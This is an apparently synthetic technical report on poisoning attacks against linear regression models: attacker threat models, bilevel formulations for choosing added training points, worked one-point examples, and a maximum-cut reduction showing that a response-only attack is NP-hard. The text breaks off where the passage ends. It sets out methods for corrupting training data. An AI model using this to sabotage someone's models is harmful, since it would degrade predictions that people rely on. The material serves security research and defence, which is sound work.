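# Poisoning attacks on regression models: choosing training points by bilevel optimisation, and why the optimum is hard to compute

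## Linear regression and the attacker who adds training points

In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with a machine-learning model's training data in order to damage the model. Against a regression model, which predicts a number, the attacker typically adds invented examples to the training set so that the model fitted to the mixture predicts badly for everyone who uses it. Choosing the examples is hard because the attacker has to judge each candidate set by the model that would result from training with it, so the attacker's optimisation problem contains the learner's. How much damage the best set does, and how hard it is to find, depend on the model, the data and the attacker's powers.

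### Four linear models

A regression data set consists of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. The features $x_i$ are $d$ numbers that describe one case, for instance the floor area, age and number of rooms of a house. The response $y_i$ is the number to predict, here the sale price. Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum,

$$f(x) = w^\top x + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is the intercept. Training picks $w$ and $b$ so that the predictions come close to the known responses. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error,

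$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

Ordinary least squares (OLS) minimises the MSE alone. Three related models minimise $\mathrm{MSE} + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$, where $\Omega$ penalises large weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model from fitting noise in its training sample. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), the main study of poisoning in this setting, attacks all four models and defines them as follows.

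| Model | Penalty $\Omega(w)$ | Effect on the weights | Closed-form solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | $0$ | none | yes, if no feature is redundant |
| Ridge | $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ | shrinks all of them | yes |
| LASSO | $\lVert w\rVert_1$ | sets some exactly to zero | not in general |
| Elastic net | $\rho\lVert w\rVert_1+(1-\rho)\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ | mixes the two, often with $\rho=0.5$ | not in general |

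Ridge regression is the easiest to analyse. Stack the features as rows of a matrix and the responses in a vector, subtract the mean from every column, and call the results $\tilde X$ and $\tilde y$. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\frac{2}{n}\tilde X^\top(\tilde X w-\tilde y)+\lambda w = 0,$$

and solving for $w$ gives

$$w=\Bigl(\tilde X^\top \tilde X+\frac{n\lambda}{2}I\Bigr)^{-1}\tilde X^\top\tilde y,\qquad b=\bar y-w^\top\bar x .$$

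The penalty excludes the intercept, which is computed from the means, as in the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024). The inverse exists for any $\lambda>0$, even with more features than points. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives OLS, and the inverse may then not exist.

The factor in front of the identity matrix varies between papers. *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression* (2026) halves the squared error, which gives $n\lambda$ where the formula above has $n\lambda/2$. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) has a plain $\lambda$, which results from not dividing the sum of squared errors by $n$. The same value of $\lambda$ can therefore produce quite different amounts of shrinkage. When the learner retrains on $n$ clean and $p$ added points and averages the squared error over all of them, the factor becomes $(n+p)\lambda/2$.

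Unlike ridge regression, LASSO has no closed-form solution. Its penalty has a kink at zero, and, as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* points out, the closest thing to a formula depends on the signs of the weights it is meant to compute. Software therefore has to find the weights iteratively, and the attacker cannot write the retrained model as an explicit function of the added points, as is possible with ridge.

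A small example shows why the attacker's choice of point matters. Four clean points lie on the line $y=x$, at $x=0, \tfrac13, \tfrac23$ and $1$, so OLS recovers the line exactly. The attacker then adds one point with response 0. If its feature value is $0.5$, the fitted line drops by $0.1$, and the mean squared error on fresh clean points at the same four positions is $0.01$. If its feature value is $1$, the line tilts to $y=\tfrac{2}{17}+\tfrac{8}{17}x$ and the error is about $0.061$, roughly six times as large.

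### Training, validation and test data

Practitioners divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit $w$ and $b$, and the validation set to make choices that training leaves open, especially the value of $\lambda$. They keep the test set untouched until the end, then use it to estimate the error on new cases. Jagielski and colleagues used equal thirds and averaged over five runs.

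In a poisoning attack, the attacker wants a model that fails on clean data in general but cannot measure that directly, and so maximises the error on a clean validation set. Because the attacker tunes the poisoning points to that set, they will tend to do more damage there than on other clean data, so researchers should report the attack's effect on a separate test set. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used separate sets, with 100 training images, 500 validation images and about 2,000 test images per class, and found that error was generally higher on the validation images than on the test images.

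### What the attacker can change

In the standard threat model, which Jagielski and colleagues set out for regression, pre-processing scales every feature and response to the interval $[0,1]$. The attacker adds $p$ points to $n$ clean ones and may place them anywhere within those bounds. Without bounds, an attacker in the toy case could do unlimited harm with one point, because the error grows with the square of the distance between the added response and the true line. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, faced the same problem with PDF files, where the features count keywords. They capped each count at 20, because an attacker free to add any number of keywords could influence training arbitrarily.

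The poisoning rate is the attacker's share of the final training set, $p/(n+p)$, where $p$ is the number of added points and $n$ the number of clean ones. Xiao and colleagues added up to 75 points to 300 clean ones, a rate of at most $75/375 = 20\%$. The rate is easy to confuse with the ratio of added to clean points, $\alpha=p/n$, which is 25% when 75 points are added. Jagielski and colleagues write $N=n+p$ and print the rate as $n/N=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The right-hand side is correct, but the left should be $p/N$, because $n/N$ is the clean share, which is 80% when 75 points are added to 300.

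Jagielski and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 4% to 20% and remarked that earlier work rarely went higher, on the grounds that an attacker can control only a small fraction of the participants in a crowdsourcing project or of the packets on a network. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) argues that higher rates are realistic. It notes that regression is used in aircraft-engine monitoring, drug development, hedge-fund management, predictive maintenance and industrial quality control, and that the training data often come from partly trusted supply chains or from networked sensors that are easy to compromise. A handful of suppliers make most of these devices, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it in many with almost no extra effort, and could control a large part of the data.

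This seems plausible to critics who repeat others' objections to the 20% ceiling, but it is an argument from how firms buy equipment, not from a recorded attack on a regression model. The incidents in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), involve chatbots, search auto-completion and image search.

Adding points is only one way to tamper with training data. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, separate attacks that change only labels, attacks that change only inputs, and attacks that change both or fabricate whole samples. The formulation of Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, also covers deletion, since it can limit the number of items by which the original and tampered sets differ. Concentrating on additions makes practical sense because,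 as Biggio and colleagues observed, an attacker usually cannot alter an existing database but can often contribute to it, for instance by sending malware to the decoy machines from which defenders gather samples. Being able only to add points also limits the attacker, who can outweigh the clean data but cannot remove it from the sum that the learner minimises.

### What the attacker knows and wants

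A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A black-box attacker, as Jagielski and colleagues use the term, knows only the features and the algorithm, so has to fit a model to a substitute data set and hope that the resulting points do similar harm to the real model. Few researchers claim that white-box knowledge is common. Biggio and colleagues called knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption" but defended it as a worst-case analysis, and Cinà and colleagues add that a defence should be tested against the worst case.

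How much an attacker gains from seeing the training set depends on the problem. Xiao and colleagues ran their attacks both with the real training set and with a substitute drawn from the same source, and saw no substantial difference. Yet *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that the difference can be large. The proof concerns LASSO used for feature selection, on data where, with high probability, there is exactly one unselected feature that a few added points could push into the selection. An attacker can look for that feature in the sample, but has to guess without it. The two findings are compatible because the theorem shows that such a problem exists, while the experiment covers one collection of PDF files.

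Attackers also differ in their aims. In an availability, or indiscriminate, attack, the attacker tries to raise the error on all predictions. In an integrity, or targeted, attack, the attacker tries to change particular predictions and leave the rest alone to avoid being noticed. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also lists availability and targeted poisoning as separate classes. Researchers working on regression have mostly studied availability attacks, which they measure by comparing the test error of the poisoned model with that of a model trained only on the clean points.

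### Why a numerical response helps the attacker

In classification, the label is a category, such as malicious or harmless, so it cannot change by a small amount, and the early attacks did not optimise it. Biggio and colleagues treat the label of the added point as "arbitrary but fixed" and search only over its features, as do Xiao and colleagues. Sometimes the attacker cannot choose the label directly. If an anti-virus program labels the submitted files, the attacker has to build files that will receive the intended label.

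In the threat model above, the attacker chooses an added point's response as well as its $d$ features. Because a regression response is a number, a method that improves the point in small steps can adjust all $d+1$ coordinates together. Jagielski and colleagues were the first to optimise features and response jointly in this way. The attacker can also make the point less conspicuous by choosing a response that does less damage. In the toy case, a response of $0.5$ at $x=1$ instead of $0$ does a quarter of the harm and lies much closer to the honest data.

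Intermediate response values are less useful when the attacker only wants to do damage. With OLS or ridge and the features held fixed, the retrained weights depend linearly on the added responses, up to a constant, so the validation error is a convex function of those responses. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so at least one most damaging choice of responses consists entirely of zeros and ones. Intermediate values still let the attacker move smoothly towards a good corner or stop short of it.

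### From classifiers to regression

The work that led to poisoning attacks on regression began with classifiers. Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. In the runs they displayed, a single attack point among 100 training images of handwritten digits raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Three years later Mei and Zhu wrote down the general two-level problem and applied it to support vector machines, logistic regression and OLS. Their OLS example used 101 yearly counts of the days on which Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen. The counts show a downward trend, and the attack altered them until the fitted slope was zero. When the sum of squared changes was penalised, the optimal attack shifted the whole series; when the sum of absolute changes was penalised, it altered one year by a large amount. In the same year as Mei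 and Zhu, Xiao and colleagues poisoned LASSO, ridge and the elastic net, which they used to select features for malware detection. At a 20% poisoning rate, the classification error under LASSO rose from 2% to 20%, and somewhat less under the other two. Jagielski and colleagues adapted that attack to the prediction of numbers in 2018. Their study was new in considering an attacker who leaves the existing records alone, adds points of their own and aims at the overall prediction error, but its description of itself as the first to consider poisoning of linear regression is too broad, given Mei and Zhu's OLS example.

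## Choosing the added points as a two-level optimisation problem

The attacker supplies data but the learner sets the weights, so the attack is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem is a constraint of another. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the general form of data poisoning and describes the other methods it surveys as heuristic approaches to it.

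Write $\theta=(w,b)$ for the model's parameters and $(x_c,y_c)$ for the $c$-th poisoning point. The outer problem, which is the attacker's, is

$$\max_{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_p,y_p)\,\in\,[0,1]^{d+1}}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x'_j;\theta^\star)-y'_j\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $\theta^\star$ has to solve the inner problem, which is the learner's:

$$\theta^\star\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n+p}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\bigr)^2+\sum_{c=1}^{p}\bigl(f(x_c;\theta)-y_c\bigr)^2\Bigr]+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

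The index $i$ runs over the $n$ clean training points and $c$ over the $p$ poisoning points. The primed pairs are $m$ clean validation points, so the outer objective is the validation error. $\arg\min$ is the set of parameters that minimise the training loss, and the constraint uses $\in$ because there may be several. The attacker chooses $p(d+1)$ numbers, or 3,825 for 75 points with 50 features, and the learner chooses $d+1$. In bilevel optimisation, the attacker is called the leader and the learner the follower, after the Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds.

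The poisoning points affect the outer objective only through $\theta^\star$, a dependence that Jagielski and colleagues describe as implicit. If the attacker moved a point and the learner kept the old parameters, the validation error would not change. Two sets of points, however different, do equal damage if training on each yields the same parameters.

The formulation treats $\lambda$ as fixed, although a learner may well tune it again on the poisoned data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues modelled such a learner for logistic regression in 2021. They found that the learner chooses a larger $\lambda$ as poisoning points accumulate, which pushes the weights towards zero, as reported in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026). An attack computed for a fixed $\lambda$ may therefore do less damage than predicted if the learner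 retunes.

### Clean training error or validation error

Researchers have used two main outer objectives. The one above needs a validation set. Xiao and colleagues scored the attack on the clean training points instead, using the learner's own criterion, penalty included. In the notation of Jagielski and colleagues, who tested both versions for regression, that objective is

$$\mathcal W_{\mathrm{tr}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i;\theta^\star)-y_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w^\star).$$

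The sum leaves out the poisoning points because nobody will use the model on them. Measuring error on the clean training data also means the attacker need not collect any more data. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) also uses clean training error but drops the penalty, as do Costa and colleagues for logistic regression. Dropping it seems right, because the penalty is part of how the learner trains, and including it in the attacker's objective rewards large weights even where they do not make the predictions worse.

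Either way the attacker assumes that a clean sample represents the cases the model will meet later. The training sample has a peculiarity, though, because the clean model was fitted to it. For OLS the clean training error splits exactly into two parts,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\bigl(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\bigr)^2=E_0+\frac1n\sum_{i}\bigl(f(x_i;\theta)-f(x_i;\theta_0)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the parameters learned from clean data alone and $E_0$ is their training error. Poisoning can only raise this quantity, and maximising it amounts to moving the predictions as far as possible from those of the clean model. Jagielski and colleagues make the same substitution in their analysis.

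The clean model rarely minimises validation error, so some poisoning points improve the model on the validation set, and moving the parameters in one direction does more harm than moving them equally far in the opposite direction. When there are few clean points and many features, the parameters can also move a long way without altering any prediction on the training set. Validation error can reflect such changes even when the training objective does not. Using it requires a second clean sample from the same source and risks tuning the attack to that sample's noise.

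*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) uses a third objective, the error on the clean and poisoning points together. Because this outer objective includes the poisoning points' own errors, an attacker can raise it by adding a point far from the fitted line, even if that point hardly moves the line. The example below contains an extreme case.

Jagielski and colleagues point out that, for a targeted attack, the outer sum includes only the cases whose predictions the attacker wants to spoil.

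### When the learner has more than one best fit

With $\lambda>0$, the ridge training loss curves upwards in every direction, so each training set has exactly one best fit. The $\in$ then becomes an equals sign, and the attacker can treat the validation error as an ordinary function of the poisoning points. Stein and Zemkoho (2026) describe this reduction for general bilevel problems in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*.

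If several parameter vectors fit the training set equally well but differ in validation error, the outer objective has no definite value. Theorists resolve this by assuming that the learner breaks ties either in the attacker's favour (the optimistic version) or against the attacker (the pessimistic version). The names follow the attacker's point of view, so the optimistic version is the defender's worst case. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues note that they don't have to choose between the two because they use ridge regression.

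The pessimistic version is awkward because it has three levels, as *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) explains. The attacker maximises the least damage among all the learner's best fits. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) stated that the optimistic version can be converted to a single level under suitable convexity and regularity assumptions, but that the pessimistic version has no straightforward conversion. Stein and Zemkoho have since constructed a conversion for it, and argue that pessimistic problems need not be inherently harder than optimistic ones.

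In regression, the choice between an optimistic and a pessimistic attacker matters again for OLS when features are redundant. Suppose a model has two features and no intercept, and the second feature is zero in every training point. Every value of the second weight then fits the training data equally well. If the only validation point has a second feature of 1, the optimistic attacker assumes unlimited error and the pessimistic attacker assumes none.

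The attacker can also remove the tie by adding one poisoning point with features $(0,\varepsilon)$ and response 1, which makes the second weight $1/\varepsilon$. The damage grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so no best attack exists. Ridge regression on the same data gives a second weight of $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon^2+N\lambda/2)$, where $N$ is the size of the poisoned training set, and this never exceeds $1/\sqrt{2N\lambda}$. More generally, when $\lambda>0$ the validation error is a continuous function on a closed, bounded box, so it has a maximum.

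Some ties between solutions don't matter to the attacker. One-hot encoding turns a category, such as a house's neighbourhood, into one column of zeros and ones per possible value. In each row those columns add up to one, duplicating the intercept, so OLS has infinitely many solutions. If that is the only redundancy, all the solutions make the same prediction for any correctly encoded house, so it makes no difference which one the learner's software returns.

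LASSO can also have ties, for instance when two features are identical, but the elastic net with $\rho<1$ cannot, because it contains a ridge term. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses the optimistic formulation for a regression attack in which the attacker perturbs existing training points within a total budget to maximise validation loss. The difficulty is greater with neural networks because the inner problem is not convex. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks that replace full retraining with several steps of gradient descent.

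### A single objective, as a ratio of polynomials

With ridge regression the attacker can eliminate the inner problem by inserting its closed-form solution. Let $z=(x,1)$ be a point's features followed by a 1 for the intercept, and let $J$ be the identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero, since the penalty excludes the intercept. Then $\theta^\star=H^{-1}g$ with

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_iz_i^\top+\sum_{c=1}^{p} z_cz_c^\top+\frac{(n+p)\lambda}{2}J,\qquad g=\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_iy_i+\sum_{c=1}^{p} z_cy_c ,$$

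and the attacker maximises

$$F=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(z_j'^\top H^{-1}g-y'_j\bigr)^2$$

over the box, with no inner problem left.

The entries of $H$ are polynomials of degree at most two in the poisoning features. Each entry of $g$ is a sum of terms containing at most one feature and one response. By Cramer's rule, $H^{-1}$ is a matrix of polynomials divided by $\det H$, so every parameter is a ratio of polynomials with denominator $\det H$, and $F$ is a ratio with denominator $(\det H)^2$. These denominators are never zero when $\lambda>0$, because $\det H$ is then positive. $F$ is quadratic in the responses, but its numerator and denominator can both reach degree $4d$ in the features, or 200 for a model with 50 features. Expanding such an expression is impractical, but $F$ can be computed for given points by solving one linear system.

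Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, also has a unique solution under a ridge penalty, but that solution has no closed form. Costa and colleagues therefore keep the parameters as variables and impose the stationarity condition as a constraint.

The formula is easier to read when only one point moves. Let $H_0$ and $\theta_0$ be the matrix and the fitted parameters without that point, computed with the same penalty term. Then

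$$\theta^\star=\theta_0+\frac{y_c-z_c^\top\theta_0}{1+z_c^\top H_0^{-1}z_c}\,H_0^{-1}z_c .$$

The numerator is the point's vertical distance from the old fit. The vector $H_0^{-1}z_c$ gives the direction in which the parameters move. Both depend on the features, and so does the denominator, so changing a feature can increase one factor and reduce another.

### One poisoning point, worked in full

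The smallest useful example has one weight, no intercept and no penalty, so $f(x)=wx$. The clean training points are $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(1,1)$, the validation point is $(1,1)$, and the attacker adds one point $(x,y)$ anywhere in the unit square. Setting the derivative of the sum of squares to zero gives

$$0.5\,(0.5w-0.5)+(w-1)+x(wx-y)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{1.25+xy}{1.25+x^2}.$$

The clean slope is 1, and the validation error is

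$$(w-1)^2=\left(\frac{x\,(y-x)}{1.25+x^2}\right)^2 .$$

The error is zero when $x=0$, because a line through the origin predicts 0 there whatever its slope. It is also zero on the diagonal $y=x$, because the added point then lies on the clean line. This diagonal divides the square into two regions.

Below the diagonal the fitted slope is less than 1, and lowering $y$ reduces it further, so the attacker sets $y=0$. Along that edge the slope is $1.25/(1.25+x^2)$, which falls as $x$ increases to 1. The best point in this region is therefore $(1,0)$, with $w=1.25/2.25\approx0.556$ and an error of about 0.198.

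Above the diagonal the slope exceeds 1, and raising $y$ always helps, so the attacker sets $y=1$. Along that edge

$$w-1=\frac{x(1-x)}{1.25+x^2},$$

and the derivative is zero where $x^2+2.5x-1.25=0$. The only root between 0 and 1 is $x\approx0.427$, which gives $w\approx1.171$ and an error of about 0.029.

| Poisoning point | Fitted slope $w$ | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.556 | 0.198 |
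| $(0.5,0)$ | 0.833 | 0.028 |
| $(0.427,1)$ | 1.171 | 0.029 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 0 |

Both $(1,0)$ and $(0.427,1)$ are local maxima, but the second does less damage. An attacker who improves a point in small steps cannot get from the second to the first, because every path between them crosses the diagonal, where the error is zero. Half the square lies above the diagonal, so a random starting position leads to the worse maximum half the time, and the attacker then does less than a sixth of the possible damage.

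The worse maximum lies between the two ends of the feature's range rather than in a corner because, with $y=1$, a larger $x$ gives the point more leverage over the slope but brings it closer to the clean line. Rounding the feature to either end of its range would make the attack harmless.

The best point overall can have an interior feature value as well. Halving the clean responses gives training points $(0.5,0.25)$ and $(1,0.5)$ and validation point $(1,0.5)$. The most damaging added point is then about $(0.656,1)$, which gives an error of 0.069, compared with 0.049 at the best corner. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues observe that the optimum lies on the boundary of the feasible region because the attacker maximises a convex quadratic function. In this example the slope is on its boundary, at the largest value any single added point can produce, but the feature value is in the interior of its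 range.

The same example can be used to compare objectives. The error on the clean training points is $0.625(w-1)^2$, so an attacker who maximises it also prefers $(1,0)$. If the validation response were 0.8 instead of 1, with the original training points, the two local maxima would stay where they were, but their validation errors would become 0.060 at $(1,0)$ and 0.138 at $(0.427,1)$. An attacker who maximises validation error would then switch to $(0.427,1)$. Using a single noisy validation point exaggerates this effect, which should shrink as the validation set grows.

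The combined error on clean and poisoning points works much worse here. It is largest at $(0,1)$, where the mean over the three training points is 0.333, compared with 0.185 at $(1,0)$, but a point at $(0,1)$ does not change the slope. If the model had an intercept, the same point would do some harm.

Choosing points one at a time can miss the best pair, because that pair need not contain the best single point. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a line fitted to a sorted list of whole numbers, called keys, predicts each key's position in the list. The best single addition always lies next to an existing key, so an attacker can find it by checking the neighbours of the existing keys. In the paper's example of a two-point attack, adding the best point each time gives 12 and then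 10, but the best pair is 37 and 38. For ordinary regression data, *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (2021) offers one method that optimises the whole set at once and another that settles a portion at a time.

### Steering the model, and changing as little as possible

An attacker might instead want the learner to learn particular parameters. In the original one-point example, adding a point can produce any slope from 0.556 to 1.171. A whole curve of points gives a slope of 1.1, including approximately $(0.15,1)$ and $(0.76,1)$. One point cannot produce a slope of 1.3, but two copies of $(0.383,1)$ give 1.306.

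Research on steering therefore focuses on which targets are attainable and how many points they take. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Suya and colleagues (2021) that converges to attainable targets under certain assumptions, and a lower bound on the number of points needed. Such guarantees do not establish how much damage a fixed number of points can do. To cause damage by steering, an attacker can pick harmful parameters and then look for points that produce them, but the result can be no more harmful than the chosen target. One of the attacks by Koh and colleagues that Costa and colleagues discuss works this way.

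Mei and Zhu considered an attacker who wants to reach a goal while disturbing the data as little as possible. They minimise the sum of two terms,

$$\min_{D}\ R(\theta_D)+E(D,D_0),$$

where $D_0$ is the original training set, $D$ the altered one and $\theta_D$ the model learned from it. The risk $R$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, and the effort $E$ measures the size of the alteration.

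Suppose the attacker can change the two clean responses in the example by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and wants to lower the slope from 1 to 0.9. The OLS slope is $0.4y_1+0.8y_2$, so the changes must satisfy $0.4\delta_1+0.8\delta_2=-0.1$. The attacker minimises effort with $\delta=(-0.05,-0.1)$ if effort is the sum of squared changes, and with $\delta=(0,-0.125)$ if it is the sum of absolute changes, the same contrast as in the Lake Mendota attack. Both problems are convex and easy to solve, because the slope is linear in the responses and the attacker minimises a convex function. An attacker who wants maximum damage has to maximise a convex function, usually while changing the features too.

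Attacks often combine steering with small changes. Using 4,601 emails, Mei and Zhu tried to make a logistic-regression spam filter ignore the word "credit". They obtained target weights by training on a copy of the data with that word's frequency set to zero, then searched for smaller changes that would lead to the same weights. The optimised changes scored 232 on their measure of effort, compared with 390 for zeroing the word. As Costa and colleagues point out, this was the only data set on which Mei and Zhu attacked logistic regression, and they did not certify that the solution was globally optimal.

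If effort means the number of added points, an attacker could find the smallest successful attack by solving the maximum-damage problem for $p=1,2,3$ and so on until the error reaches the goal. In their experiments, Mei and Zhu measure effort by how far existing values move, so their results cannot be converted into the damage from adding $p$ points.

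## What NP-hardness does and does not say about the attack

Papers on poisoning often justify approximate methods by stating that the exact problem is NP-hard. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, for instance, call their bilevel attack on regression strongly NP-hard, citing earlier work. The usual argument, that poisoning is a bilevel program and bilevel programming is NP-hard, does not prove that poisoning is NP-hard, although both premises are true. A direct proof is possible, but only for an attacker whose choices are restricted.

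Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions, so we first restate the attack as one by asking whether an attacker with $p$ points can push the validation error to at least $t$. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation to it, called a reduction, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it, as Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) explain in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*.

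### The first premise

In the simplest bilevel programs, the leader and the follower each optimise a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Jeroslow proved in 1985 that even these bilevel linear programs are NP-hard. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) describes later results. Ben-Ayed and Blair found another proof, and Hansen, Jaumard and Savard showed in 1992 that the problem is still hard when the two players have exactly opposed objectives. More recently, Buchheim proved that bilevel linear programming is in NP, which makes it NP-complete.

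Sugishita and Carvalho prove that the problem remains NP-complete even when the leader controls a single number and every variable lies between 0 and 1. Their proof starts from a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables. The leader picks a number $\theta$, and the follower's linear program computes the first $n$ base-3 digits of $\theta$, so that one number encodes an assignment of truth values. The best objective value is $-1$ if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if none does.

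Harder inner problems raise the difficulty above NP, to a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, whose questions have the form "is there a choice for the leader such that, whatever the follower does, some easily checked condition holds?" Bolte and colleagues prove that bilevel problems with polynomial objectives of degree at most five are $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, even when the follower's variables range over a simple box. *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) establishes $\Sigma_2^p$-completeness for linear bilevel programs with whole-number variables. *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020) places the easier, ordinary linear case inside NP, but also classes it as strongly NP-hard, which means it stays hard even if all the numbers in the input are small.

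### Why poisoning does not inherit the hardness

A proof that poisoning is NP-hard must reduce a known NP-hard problem to poisoning. Writing the attack as a bilevel program is a reduction in the opposite direction, so poisoning could still be an easy special case of bilevel programming. Linear programs are one such case, since a linear program is a bilevel program whose follower has nothing to decide, and it can be solved in polynomial time.

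The proofs for linear bilevel programs also rely on the follower's inequality constraints. These divide the feasible set into pieces, potentially one for each combination of constraints that hold with equality. With $m$ constraints there can be $2^m$ combinations, and the leader may have to search them all. Ridge regression has no such constraints, and its single best fit varies smoothly with the data.

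Ridge has a strongly convex inner problem, which Bolte and colleagues call "a very favorable situation" because the inner problem then behaves like an ordinary equation. Plain convexity is much weaker, and they show that the leader's objective can still jump under it when the follower has several equally good responses. Their $\Sigma_2^p$ result does not carry over to ridge either, because solving one linear system is enough to compute how much damage a proposed attack does.

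*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) calls the attacker's problem hard in an informal sense, because the attacker has to work out how the added points will change the weights. Solving the linear system for this takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. That rules the method out for a large neural network, but the computation is trivial for a regression with 50 features.

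Any claim of hardness has to specify which attack it covers, because some attacks on regression are easy to compute. When the attacker changes only the responses and wants a particular slope for the least effort, the problem is convex, as in the Lake Mendota attack. For a line fitted to sorted keys, *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (2020) finds the best single poisoning point in one pass.

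A limited search for a published proof that the regression attack itself is NP-hard found none.

### A reduction from maximum cut

The following derivation is original to this report. It applies to an attacker who controls the responses of the poisoning points but not their features.

A graph consists of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. The maximum-cut problem asks for a division of the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run from one group to the other. It is a standard NP-hard problem. To turn a graph with $d$ nodes into a poisoning problem with $d$ features, let $e_j$ be the feature vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and build three sets of points:

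- for each node $j$, a clean training point $(e_j,0)$;
- for each node $j$, a poisoning point $(e_j,y_j)$, where the attacker chooses $y_j$ between 0 and 1;
- for each edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, a clean validation point $(e_i-e_j,\,0)$.

The learner fits ridge regression without an intercept and minimises the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. (Under the earlier convention, with a mean squared error and a halved penalty, this $\lambda$ equals $d$ times the one used there.) Each training point involves only one feature, so the learner can set each weight separately by minimising

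$$w_j^2+(w_j-y_j)^2+\lambda w_j^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w_j=\frac{y_j}{2+\lambda}.$$

The model predicts $w_i-w_j$ at the validation point for the edge between $i$ and $j$, where the correct response is 0. Summed over the edges, the validation error is

$$\sum_{\text{edges }ij}(w_i-w_j)^2=\frac{1}{(2+\lambda)^2}\sum_{\text{edges }ij}(y_i-y_j)^2 .$$

This is a convex function of the responses, so some optimal attack sets every response to 0 or 1, which divides the nodes into two groups. An edge contributes 1 to the right-hand sum if its ends have different responses and 0 otherwise. The largest possible error is therefore the size of the largest cut divided by $(2+\lambda)^2$. An algorithm that decides whether the attacker can achieve an error of at least $k/(2+\lambda)^2$ would also decide whether the graph has a cut of at least $k$ edges, so the attacker's problem is NP-hard.

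The response-only attack is also in NP when the data are rational numbers, because a list of zeros and ones serves as the certificate, and checking it means solving one linear system. The attack is therefore NP-complete. It is strongly NP-hard, because every number in the construction's data is 0, 1 or $-1$.

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the same result for OLS. It also holds for LASSO and the elastic net if the penalty is small enough to allow nonzero weights. In each case the attacker can move each weight independently between 0 and the same maximum $M$, so the largest error is $M^2$ times the largest cut. For example, under LASSO with penalty $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$, $M=(2-\lambda)/4$ for any $\lambda$ below 2.

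The attack is hard because the outer problem requires maximising a convex function over a box with many dimensions. The inner problem, usually given as the reason, adds almost no difficulty because the learner computes each weight with a single division.

### A triangle and a square

The smallest interesting graph is a triangle, whose largest cut has two edges. The attacker has three responses to choose.

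| Responses $(y_1,y_2,y_3)$ | $\sum(y_i-y_j)^2$ | Summed error with $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,0.5,1)$ | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| $(1,0,0)$ | 2 | 0.5 |

An attacker who improves the responses in small steps follows the gradient, which for any graph is

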